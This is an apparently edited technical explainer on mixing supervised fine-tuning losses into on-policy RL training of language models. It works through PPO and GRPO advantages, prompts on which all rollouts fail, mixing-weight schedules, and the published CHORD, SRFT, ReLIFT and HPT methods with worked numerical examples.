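# Mixing off-policy auxiliary supervision into on-policy RL fine-tuning of language models

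## What on-policy reinforcement learning and supervised losses each do

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning trains a language model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or a second model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer supplies a good answer and the optimiser makes it more likely, with no scoring step. Some developers combine the two by adding a supervised loss to the RL loss at each training step. In RL terms, the model being trained is the policy, and each complete response it samples during training is a rollout. Rollouts from the current policy are on-policy data, and text from any other source is off-policy data.

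### The supervised loss

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with parameters $\theta$. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\; \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

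Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. SFT takes a target response $y^*$, often an expert trace (a worked solution from a stronger model or a person), and minimises the negative logarithm of its probability:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss in this form. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides it by the number of target tokens in the batch, so that length alone does not make the loss larger. A target token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gives it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gives it probability 0.01. Most of the loss therefore comes from expert tokens that the model was unlikely to produce.

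SFT raises the probability of every target token, whether or not that token mattered to the solution. It also conditions each prediction on the expert's earlier tokens, so it doesn't train the model to continue from its own text, mistakes included, as it must at inference. Zhang and colleagues list this mismatch, known as exposure bias, as one of SFT's weaknesses. The supervised loss also does not track accuracy closely. When Woodward and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on physics solutions, its accuracy on new problems kept rising after the loss had begun to show overtraining.

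### The policy gradient

RL has a score in place of a target. The aim is to raise the expected reward $J$, and the standard estimate of the direction in which to move the parameters is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[A(x,y) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over responses sampled from the policy. The advantage $A$ is the response's reward minus a baseline, an estimate of the reward the policy usually gets on that prompt. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average.

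Apart from the factor $A$, the term inside the brackets is the one SFT uses to make a target response more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO algorithm described below, puts both methods into one formula that multiplies each token's gradient by a coefficient, which is always 1 for SFT and is the advantage for RL. So the policy gradient amounts to reward-weighted SFT on the model's own samples. Unlike in plain SFT, the weight can be negative, in which case the update makes the response less likely.

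The same paper tests how much each difference matters, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model. One run fine-tuned the model on correct answers sampled once, from its starting version. Another used correct answers sampled afresh from the current version as training went on. The two performed similarly early on, but fresh sampling then did clearly better, as one would expect once the model had moved away from the version that wrote the old answers. GRPO, which also makes poor answers less likely, did better still, though this comparison is less clean because GRPO used scores from a learned reward model and the other runs used a right-or-wrong rule.

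### Importance ratios, clipping and stale rollouts

Generating rollouts is expensive, so developers like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the data come from a slightly older policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed for this situation, tracks the change with an importance ratio for each token:

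$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the rollout. A token that had probability 0.20 at sampling time and has 0.25 now has a ratio of 1.25. PPO maximises

$$J_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\big]$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage at token $t$ and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer end of it. Take $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If the advantage is positive, pushing a token's ratio past 1.2 earns nothing more, and its gradient drops to zero. If the advantage is negative, the same happens below 0.8. The minimum keeps the correction alive in the other direction: a good token whose ratio has fallen to 0.7 still receives its full push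 upward.

Schulman and colleagues tested whether clipping was necessary on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With no limit on the ratio, the average score was −0.39, worse than random. With clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it was 0.82. These scores do not transfer to language models because the experiments used tiny networks to move simulated limbs, but taking many unrestrained steps on old data is dangerous for language models too.

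"On-policy" is a matter of degree. Strictly, it describes only the first update on a batch, when every importance ratio equals 1. *DeepSeekMath* meets this definition by reporting a single update per batch. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) collect rollouts in batches of 128 and update on 64 at a time. They acknowledge using "on-policy" loosely, for samples from a distribution close to the current policy. Later mini-batches are staler, as *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) points out. A second mismatch arises because separate software engines usually generate the text and compute the gradients, and they give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. This numerical mismatch can be removed, but *Router Drift Control* (2026) notes that doing so does not reduce staleness from sequential updates or from generating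 text in parallel with training.

Training on stale rollouts can lower accuracy, but extra updates on them can still help when the supply of rollouts is fixed. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) compared runs at an equal number of gradient steps and found that going from 4 to 16 updates per batch of rollouts lowered average accuracy for all three RL algorithms tested. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) trained only on one fixed set of rollouts. Small batches, which meant 1,259 updates on increasingly stale data, reached 44.2% average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, against 41.9% for large batches with far fewer updates. The extra updates helped more than the staleness hurt, though the paper found that occasional fresh rollouts still helped. Both results concern text from a recent version of the same model. Expert traces come from a different source, and the probability that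 source assigned to each token is often unknown.

### Group baselines and the prompt that yields no gradient

PPO normally gets its baseline from a value model, a second network, often about as large as the policy, which learns to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the mean reward of the group serves as the baseline:

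$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

GRPO gives every token of rollout $i$ the same advantage $A_i$, which then enters PPO's clipped objective. Dropping the value model saves memory, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO then usually needs many more samples per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the other answers in its group.

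Suppose the policy tries a maths problem eight times and a checker gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one. Two attempts are correct. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2 \times 6}/8 = 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The two successes together weigh as much as the six failures. Other outcomes give other weights:

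| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

Some implementations divide by $G-1$ inside the square root, which changes +1.73 and −0.58 to +1.62 and −0.54. The Dr. GRPO variant skips the division by $\sigma$ and uses +0.75 and −0.25.

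In the most important case, the top row, all eight attempts fail, so each reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. (The formula gives 0/0, so code either adds a small constant to the denominator or sets the advantage to zero directly.) The reward then changes no parameters, even though the policy has written eight long attempts. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove a general version for right-or-wrong rewards in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. At the first update on a group, GRPO's step equals $\sigma$ times the difference between the average gradient of the correct rollouts and that of the wrong ones. $\sigma$ is largest when the group is evenly split and zero when its rollouts are all correct or all wrong.

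Unanimous groups are common. A prompt that the policy solves with probability $p$ produces one with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight rollouts, that is under 1% for $p = 0.5$ but 66% for $p = 0.05$. Bay and Yearick estimate a rate of 44% at eight rollouts per prompt on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, ran the small model Qwen3-1.7B eight times on each of 37,970 competition-style problems before any training. It failed all eight attempts on 34.3% of the problems and succeeded in all eight on 17.1%. Larger groups reduce the share of unanimous groups only slowly. In training, it fell from 62% with four rollouts per prompt to 31% with thirty-two.

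One remedy is to skip such prompts. *DAPO* (2025) samples more prompts than it needs and discards those on which the policy is always right or always wrong. In one of Koyluoglu's configurations, this meant generating 137 rollouts per step to train on 64. Koyluoglu's own method avoids most of this waste by predicting before generation which prompts will give mixed results. Neither approach helps with a problem where $p = 0$, because filtering cannot produce a correct rollout if the model has none (Beliaev, 2026, *Max Out GRPO Signal*).

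A prompt can leave that state, because training on other problems changes the parameters that the policy uses for every prompt. Koyluoglu cites a run on search tasks in which about 20% of the queries went from unanimous to mixed results during training. But the RL loss gives no direct training signal on a problem that the policy cannot yet solve.

### Adding a second loss

A second source of gradient fills that gap. In its general form the combined loss is

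$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{aux}}$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the PPO or GRPO objective with its sign reversed, $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the auxiliary loss, and the mixing coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. Zhang and colleagues write the weights as $1-\mu$ and $\mu$, which is the same thing up to overall scale with $\lambda = \mu/(1-\mu)$; a $\mu$ of 0.2 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.25. On the problem with eight failures the reward contributes nothing, and an expert trace for that problem still contributes its full gradient times $\lambda$.

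A second loss can serve three purposes, the first of which is to teach the model behaviour that its own rollouts never reach. Yan and colleagues argue that RL on a model's own outputs mostly amplifies behaviour it already has. Koyluoglu's results fit that view. After training, the model solved about 36 of 500 test problems that it had never solved before, but two runs differing only in their random seed disagreed on about 32 such problems, so most of these new solutions were due to sampling luck. The model instead became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. The runs used a small model and mostly lasted only 250 steps, so they do not establish a limit for longer training. Yan and colleagues give more direct evidence that outside data helps. RL alone could train Llama 3.1 8B only on simplified problems, while a version that added expert traces to the rollout group also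 worked on harder ones.

A developer may instead want to preserve abilities the model already has. The RL loss depends only on the reward for the RL prompts, so a parameter change that raises the mathematics score but ruins the model's French lowers the loss. Adding the next-token loss on a sample of pretraining text, the broad collection of documents the model first learned from, penalizes the damage to French.

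The remaining purpose is to give the model a property that the reward does not measure. For example, a checker that compares final answers does not test whether the model refuses dangerous requests. Developers can use examples of the desired refusals as SFT targets, or add a contrastive loss, which pushes apart the model's scores for, say, a good and a bad response. The auxiliary prompts usually differ from the RL prompts, so the developer relies on the property carrying over from one set to the other.

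Three other techniques resemble an auxiliary loss but work differently. One is an auxiliary reward, such as a bonus for correct formatting, which is added to the score before the advantage is calculated. It can only re-rank rollouts that the policy has already sampled. Its effect can also be larger than its size suggests. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and four of them earn a formatting bonus of 0.1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, exactly as if four answers had been correct. The prompt now produces a strong gradient that comes entirely from formatting. Raising the bonus to 0.2 would not change the advantages, because dividing by $\sigma$ cancels the increase. An auxiliary loss is not normalised this way, so its weight $\lambda$ still scales its contribution to the gradient.

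A KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before RL. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. PPO for language models traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, whereas *DeepSeekMath* adds it to the loss with a weight $\beta$ of 0.04, using the per-token estimate

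$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

which is zero when policy and reference agree on the token and positive otherwise. In the second arrangement it looks just like an auxiliary loss. But GRPO computes it on the policy's own rollouts, so it brings in no new text, and it resists change only on the prompts that RL visits. It also survives when the advantages vanish: with a KL term in the loss, a prompt with eight failures does move the parameters, back toward the reference model. Schulman and colleagues tested a different KL penalty, measured against the policy of the previous batch, which limits the size of each step and leaves total drift free. Yan, Zhang and Woodward, with their respective colleagues, all leave the reference penalty out.

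An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over more tokens. The entropy of a next-token distribution is $-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\pi_\theta(v)$, summed over the tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. RL tends to lower entropy because it keeps strengthening whatever has worked. If the policy becomes nearly deterministic (entropy collapse), its eight rollouts will be almost identical. Yan and colleagues add the bonus with a coefficient of 0.01. Woodward and colleagues found that they could do without one by raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens grow more. The bonus favours varied attempts whether or not they are correct. On the problem with eight failures, it makes the next eight attempts differ more from one another, whereas an expert trace gives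 the model a solution.

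## Ways of combining the two losses and setting their balance

Developers can use expert traces in RL training in four ways. They can add a weighted SFT loss on the trace to the RL loss. They can include the trace in the group of rollouts for its prompt, where it receives a reward and an advantage like any other response. They can alternate between RL-only and SFT-only steps. Or they can choose one of the two losses for each prompt, using a rule based on how well the policy did on that prompt.

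The way the losses are combined determines which prompts need expert traces. A separate supervised loss can use traces for any prompts. On a tool-use task, Zhang and colleagues trained with 5,000 RL prompts and only 500 expert traces. A trace added to a rollout group has to answer that group's prompt, so they had to generate traces for all 5,000 prompts to run two methods that add traces this way. Methods that alternate or switch between the losses can use traces for only the prompts the policy fails, but developers don't know in advance which prompts those will be.

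The routes overlap. Zhang and colleagues point out that SFT followed by RL is a weighted sum of the two losses, with all the weight first on SFT and then on RL, and that alternation switches the weight back and forth. Much of the design problem is therefore how the weight should vary over time and between prompts.

### The weighted sum

Zhang and colleagues call their method CHORD. At each step on mathematics problems, the policy writes eight rollouts for each of 32 problems, and the scores give the GRPO loss. The trainer also draws 64 expert traces on other problems and computes their average SFT loss per token. The step then minimises

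$$(1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\, L_{\text{SFT}}$$

Raising $\mu$ in this formula also lowers the weight on the RL loss. At $\mu = 0.9$, $\lambda$ is 9 and the RL loss has a tenth of the weight it has in pure RL. Zhang and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient, so scaling the whole loss by a constant has little effect and the ratio $\lambda$ matters instead. With an optimiser that doesn't rescale updates this way, $\mu$ changes the effective learning rate as well as the balance.

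A natural way to choose $\lambda$ is to print both losses and scale them to a similar size. This doesn't work, because the value of the GRPO loss says almost nothing about the strength of its gradient. At the first update after sampling, every importance ratio is 1, so each token contributes its rollout's advantage and nothing else. If the rollouts have equal length, the loss is minus the average advantage of the group, and that average is zero by construction. With two correct answers out of eight,

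$$L_{\text{GRPO}} = -\tfrac{1}{8}\,(2 \times 1.73 - 6 \times 0.58) \approx 0$$

The gradient is a different matter. For rollouts of $T$ tokens it is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{GRPO}} = -\frac{1}{8T}\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

and the eight terms don't cancel, because the eight texts differ. A developer who scaled the SFT loss down to match the RL loss would end up with a $\lambda$ of about zero.

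When answers differ in length, the loss is non-zero but still doesn't measure how well the policy performs. If the two correct answers have 500 tokens each, the six wrong ones have 1,000 each, and the code averages over all tokens, as CHORD does, the loss is +0.25. If the lengths are swapped, the loss is −0.35, though the policy solves the problem just as often.

The scale of the SFT loss is arbitrary because it depends on how the loss is averaged. The expert traces for CHORD's mathematics runs averaged 6,132 tokens, so summing the loss over a trace instead of averaging it would multiply the gradient by several thousand. A published $\lambda$ is therefore usable only together with its averaging rule. Comparing the sizes of the two gradients is a better guide, but it requires a separate backward pass for each loss. The comparison also goes out of date during training, because the GRPO gradient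 shrinks as more groups contain only responses with the same reward. With a fixed $\lambda$, the expert data can then account for a growing share of each update.

### Changing the weight during training

Zhang and colleagues had another reason to vary the weight, which came from an experiment with SFT alone. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that already follows instructions, on solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and tracked its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark. Accuracy fell over the first few epochs, rose above its starting level, and then slipped a little, a pattern they call "shift-readapt-overfit". At first, DeepSeek-R1's way of writing disrupts the model's own, and exposure bias makes the drop worse. Accuracy recovers once the model writes enough like DeepSeek-R1 to benefit from the training, then slips as the model overfits the limited set of solutions.

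Their other measurements are consistent with the first phase. After one epoch on 5,000 traces, accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition had dropped from 11.7% to 8.5%, while the average response had grown from 659 tokens to 9,966, which is longer than the expert's solutions.

CHORD's schedule is meant to get through the disruption early and reduce the weight on expert data before the model overfits to it. It lowers $\mu$ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps and keeps it there, so $\lambda$ falls from 9 to about 0.05. Zhang and colleagues compared this with fixed $\mu$ values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 ($\lambda$ of 1, 0.11 and 0.02). Every fixed value gave a lower reward than the schedule. The smallest did the least damage but gave no significant gain over pure RL. They argue that fixed weights do worse because the model has to accommodate two ways of reasoning for the whole run and settles on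 neither.

The schedule's final weight of 0.05 lies between two of the fixed weights that did worse, so the small amount of SFT it keeps permanently can't explain its success on its own. The success must come from the heavy early phase or from the combination of the two. A run with the same first 200 steps and no SFT afterwards would have distinguished these explanations. The comparison also relies on reward curves from training, with no benchmark scores for the fixed weights. The schedule reduced the disruption but didn't eliminate it, since the reward still dipped before it rose.

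The result may hold mainly for models with an established style. Zhang and colleagues also trained a base model, which had no instruction training, at a fixed $\mu$ of 0.1. Its reward rose steadily, whereas the instruction-tuned model was unstable at the same setting. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also started from a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and reports a preliminary experiment in which adding the two losses with equal weight beat pure RL. A fixed weight also worked on the instruction-tuned model once CHORD gave individual expert tokens different weights, which is a form of correction for off-policy data.

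There is also no rule for how long the decay should last. Zhang and colleagues set it to 200 steps in mathematics runs of up to 1,500 steps, 30 steps in tool-use runs of up to 100, and 50 steps in a 200-step run on medical questions.

They also tried to let the policy's progress set the weight, with

$$\mu = \max(0,\ \tau - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the current rollouts and $\tau$ is a threshold. With $\tau = 0.5$, a mean reward of 0.3 gives $\mu = 0.2$, and SFT stops once the reward reaches 0.5. On BFCL, a benchmark of function calls, this scored 78.1%, against 77.6% for the fixed decay and 77.1% for pure RL. With $\tau = 0.7$ it scored 75.6%, worse than not using the expert data at all. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the higher threshold kept applying SFT to a policy that was already doing fairly well. The rule could also feed on itself: if SFT lowers the reward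 at first, as the shift phase suggests, the formula responds by raising the SFT weight. In any case the threshold needed heavy tuning. Moving it by 0.2 cost 2.5 points, more than twice what the better setting had gained over pure RL.

### Expert traces among the rollouts

Fu and colleagues apply an SFT loss to each expert trace and simultaneously add the trace to the policy's eight rollouts as an extra member of the group, an idea they take from Yan and colleagues.

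Including the expert trace in the group restores the learning signal on a prompt where every rollout fails. With eight wrong rollouts and one correct trace, the mean reward is 1/9 and the standard deviation is 0.31, so the trace gets an advantage of +2.83 and each failed rollout gets −0.35. The trace's advantage falls to +0.35 when seven of the eight rollouts are correct, and to zero when all eight are. The trace therefore has the most influence on prompts where the policy does worst, with no coefficient to tune. Computing the gradient is a further difficulty, because the importance ratio needs the probability that the expert gave each token. Fu and colleagues set that probability to 1 and omit clipping.

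Adding a high-scoring trace to a group lowers the advantages of the other rollouts, because normalised advantages always sum to zero. Their argument that such traces raise the advantages of the entire group, and so encourage optimistic exploration, therefore can't be right as stated. In the group with two correct rollouts out of eight, adding a correct trace lowers the advantage of the correct rollouts from +1.73 to +1.41 and that of the incorrect ones from −0.58 to −0.71, so the policy gets less credit for its own successes and a larger penalty for its failures.

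For the SFT loss, Fu and colleagues derive the weight from the policy's entropy $H$. They had found that SFT applied after RL was destructive: the average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 49.4% to 37.4%, while entropy, which RL had driven very low, shot up. They took entropy as a gauge of how well the policy was absorbing the two kinds of training and set two weights by it:

$$w_{\text{SFT}} = 0.5\, e^{-H}, \qquad w_{\text{RL}} = 0.1\, e^{H}$$

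$w_{\text{SFT}}$ multiplies the SFT loss and serves as $\lambda$. $w_{\text{RL}}$ multiplies the loss on the policy's correct rollouts, while incorrect rollouts keep a weight of 1. The optimiser treats both weights as constants, so the policy can't reduce its loss by changing its entropy to alter them. At an entropy of 1, $w_{\text{SFT}}$ is 0.18 and $w_{\text{RL}}$ is 0.27. At an entropy of 0.1, they are 0.45 and 0.11. As the policy becomes more deterministic, the loss puts more weight on expert data and less on the policy's own correct rollouts, and both changes should slow entropy collapse. Expert data gets less weight when the policy is very uncertain, because Fu and colleagues expect a mismatched expert to do more harm then.

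If entropy falls during training, as it usually does in RL, $w_{\text{SFT}}$ rises, whereas CHORD's weight only goes down.

In an ablation, Fu and colleagues fixed each weight in turn at 1.0. The average score fell from 59.1% to 55.1% with $w_{\text{SFT}}$ fixed and to 56.2% with $w_{\text{RL}}$ fixed. They conclude that adapting the weights to entropy helps. But $w_{\text{SFT}}$ can never exceed 0.5, so fixing it at 1.0 also at least doubled the weight of the expert data. Fixing $w_{\text{RL}}$ at 1.0 likewise raised it several-fold at low entropy. The right comparison would have fixed the weights near the averages their formulas produced. Fu and colleagues also report that their method keeps entropy fairly stable. If so, the weights didn't change much, and their size may explain more of the gain than their adaptivity.

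### Alternating RL and SFT steps

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, keep the two losses in separate steps and reserve SFT for problems the model can't learn from through RL. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 120 steps with RL and, separately, with SFT, then tested both models on 1,000 held-out problems, sorted by how many of eight attempts the original model had got right. The RL model improved more on problems that the original had solved at least three times. The SFT model improved more on those the original had never solved, but it also failed some that the original could solve.

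Their method, ReLIFT, works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight rollouts per problem and takes an ordinary GRPO step.
2. Any problem with no correct rollout goes into a buffer, together with an expert solution whose final answer a checker has confirmed.
3. When the buffer holds enough problems (64 in the recommended setting), the trainer takes one SFT step on a batch of them, with a small entropy bonus.
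4. RL resumes.

The balance depends on how often the buffer fills and on the learning rate of the SFT steps, not on a coefficient $\lambda$. A weak policy fails many problems, so SFT steps are frequent at the start and become rarer as the policy improves. People or a stronger model could in principle supply the solutions on demand during RL, but Ma and colleagues collected them from DeepSeek-R1 before their experiments. The run used 8,640 of the 46,000 available solutions.

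ReLIFT's score depended heavily on when it took SFT steps and which problems it used for them. Ma and colleagues report average scores over five mathematics benchmarks and one general benchmark. The untrained model scored 31.4% and ReLIFT scored 52.6%. Taking an SFT step after every eighth RL step regardless of need, with the same number of expert solutions, gave 49.1%. Filling the buffer with problems that the policy could sometimes solve gave 45.5%. Taking an SFT step after every RL step, on the same batch of problems, gave 23.8%, which is below the untrained model's score.

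Ma and colleagues say this collapse is "probably" due to conflicting objectives. Some interference is plausible, since neither method was harmful alone (pure RL reached 46.9% and pure SFT 49.0%). But they did not measure the gradients, and there are other possible explanations. Their pure SFT run used a learning rate fifty times higher than the SFT steps inside ReLIFT, so the alternating run may have been stuck in something like the shift phase. Its responses also averaged 6,743 tokens, close to the limit of 8,192, so many of them may have been cut off before giving an answer.

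The paper reports 48.6% for a summed loss on the same data, which would be a useful comparison, but that row of the table is hard to trust. Its response lengths are identical to those of pure SFT on all six benchmarks, and its accuracy is identical on three of them, which suggests a copying error.

A second ablation varied the size of the buffer and the standard for entering it. The figures are average accuracy in per cent on the five mathematics benchmarks after 400 steps:

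| Problems admitted | Buffer of 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 correct | 41.1 | 49.0 | 47.8 | 45.9 |
| At most 1 of 8 | 40.5 | 40.4 | 49.3 | 47.1 |
| At most 2 of 8 | 39.2 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.1 |

The best results lie on a diagonal. A looser standard fills the buffer faster, and a larger buffer compensates by taking longer to fill. The good settings therefore probably share a similar frequency of SFT steps, more than an exact level of problem difficulty. The top row supports this. Halving the buffer from 64 to 32 leaves the rate of expert solutions roughly unchanged but splits them into twice as many updates, and accuracy drops by eight points. Ma and colleagues also blame overly frequent SFT steps. They recommend the strictest standard because it needs the fewest expert solutions.

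### Choosing a loss for each prompt

Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), introduced by Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025) in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, uses nearly the same trigger as ReLIFT but has no buffer. It samples eight rollouts for each prompt and computes the fraction $P$ that are correct. If $P$ is at or below a threshold $\gamma$, the prompt contributes only the SFT loss on its expert trace. Otherwise it contributes only the RL loss. One batch can contain both kinds of prompts, so HPT trains on the expert solution immediately, whereas ReLIFT may hold it in the buffer while the policy changes.

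For the Qwen models, Lv and colleagues set $\gamma = 0$, so HPT uses SFT on a prompt only when all eight responses fail. Such a group has no RL gradient, so switching to SFT loses no RL signal. HPT is then identical to a weighted sum of the two losses in which $\lambda$ is 1 on these prompts and 0 on the rest.

Raising the threshold to $\gamma = 1/8$ also sends prompts with one success in eight to SFT, so the single correct answer no longer receives the large advantage (+2.65) that GRPO would have given it. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.9% with $\gamma = 0$, 38.7% with 1/8 and 39.0% with 2/8. But Lv and colleagues chose 2/8 for Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged under 5% on these benchmarks before training, and they advise adjusting the threshold to the model and data.

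With this switch, SFT supplied most of the early updates, then its share fell and levelled off just above zero. The 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed in the SFT-heavy phase longer than the 7-billion-parameter one. The decline resembles CHORD's decay, but its speed depends on the policy's failures, so nobody has to choose a number of steps.

Lv and colleagues also used the switch to compare two ways of learning from the same expert traces. Replacing the SFT loss on failed prompts with an off-policy RL loss in the style of Yan and colleagues lowered the average from 41.9% to 38.1%, and mixing the two losses gave 40.3%. On this small model, at least, plain SFT worked best on the prompts the switch selected.

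### Whether a shared objective removes the conflict

Lv and colleagues support HPT with a theoretical argument that SFT and RL are two parts of one optimisation problem. It begins with the premise that post-training should maximise the expected reward while keeping the policy close to the demonstrations:

$$J_\lambda(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{demo}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

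Here $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution that the expert traces come from. Lv and colleagues write $\mu$ for $\lambda$ and $\pi_\beta$ for $\pi_{\text{demo}}$. Unlike GRPO's usual KL penalty, this term averages over the expert's text.

The next step is to differentiate. The KL term equals the average of $\log \pi_{\text{demo}} - \log \pi_\theta$ over the demonstrations, and only $\log \pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters. So

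$$\nabla_\theta J_\lambda = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{demo}}}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

The left-hand term is the policy gradient and the right-hand term is the SFT gradient times $\lambda$.

The two averages are over different distributions. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi_\theta$ turns the average over demonstrations into an average over rollouts, and the terms merge:

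$$\nabla_\theta J_\lambda = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\Big(r + \lambda\,\frac{\pi_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

The expression in round brackets is the unified advantage. It includes an imitation bonus for responses that the expert writes more often than the policy does. A response that the expert would never write gets no bonus. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and a response is 100 times more likely under the expert than under the policy, the bonus is 10, which is much larger than a reward of 1.

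Finally, Lv and colleagues write the gradients of SFT, PPO, GRPO and several other methods in one form:

$$\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}\;\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\;\hat A\;\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$$

The methods differ in the advantage estimate $\hat A$, the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ they divide by, and the mask $\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}$, which removes the gradient from some tokens, as clipping does. SFT has no mask, sets $\hat A = 1$ and divides by the current policy's probability, whereas GRPO divides by the probability at sampling time. Lv and colleagues conclude that SFT and RL optimise a single objective and can share one loss "without intrinsic conflict".

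The derivation of the gradient is correct, but a long expert solution may be so improbable under the policy that no rollout will ever reproduce it. The merged average therefore can't guide sampling in practice, and training still needs the expert traces. Lv and colleagues also acknowledge that the methods, as commonly used, are biased in different ways. For example, setting the expert's unknown probabilities to 1 introduces a large bias, and no realistic set of demonstrations covers enough of the possible responses to satisfy the theory.

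However, the conclusion does not follow if "conflict" means that progress on one loss can undo progress on the other. Any two differentiable losses can be added together, including losses that conflict in this way. The derivation also doesn't depend on the quality of the demonstrations, so it would be the same if every expert trace ended in a wrong answer.

Gradients can conflict even when the expert is always right. Take one prompt with three possible answers: a short correct solution, the expert's long correct solution and a wrong answer. The policy has one adjustable score for each and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The gradients below show how each aim would change the scores:

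| Answer | Probability | Reward gradient | SFT gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 0.8 | +0.08 | −0.8 |
| Expert's, correct | 0.1 | +0.01 | +0.9 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.1 |

The inner product of the two gradients is −0.064 + 0.009 + 0.009 = −0.046, which is negative, so a small SFT step lowers the expected reward. SFT lowers the probability of the short solution, and some of that probability moves to the wrong answer. If SFT continues, the wrong answer's probability rises from 0.10 to about 0.13, then falls once the expert's solution reaches a probability of about 0.3 and the inner product turns positive. Accuracy therefore dips and recovers, like the first two phases of the curve that Zhang and colleagues observed, although a real model's accuracy also dips for other reasons.

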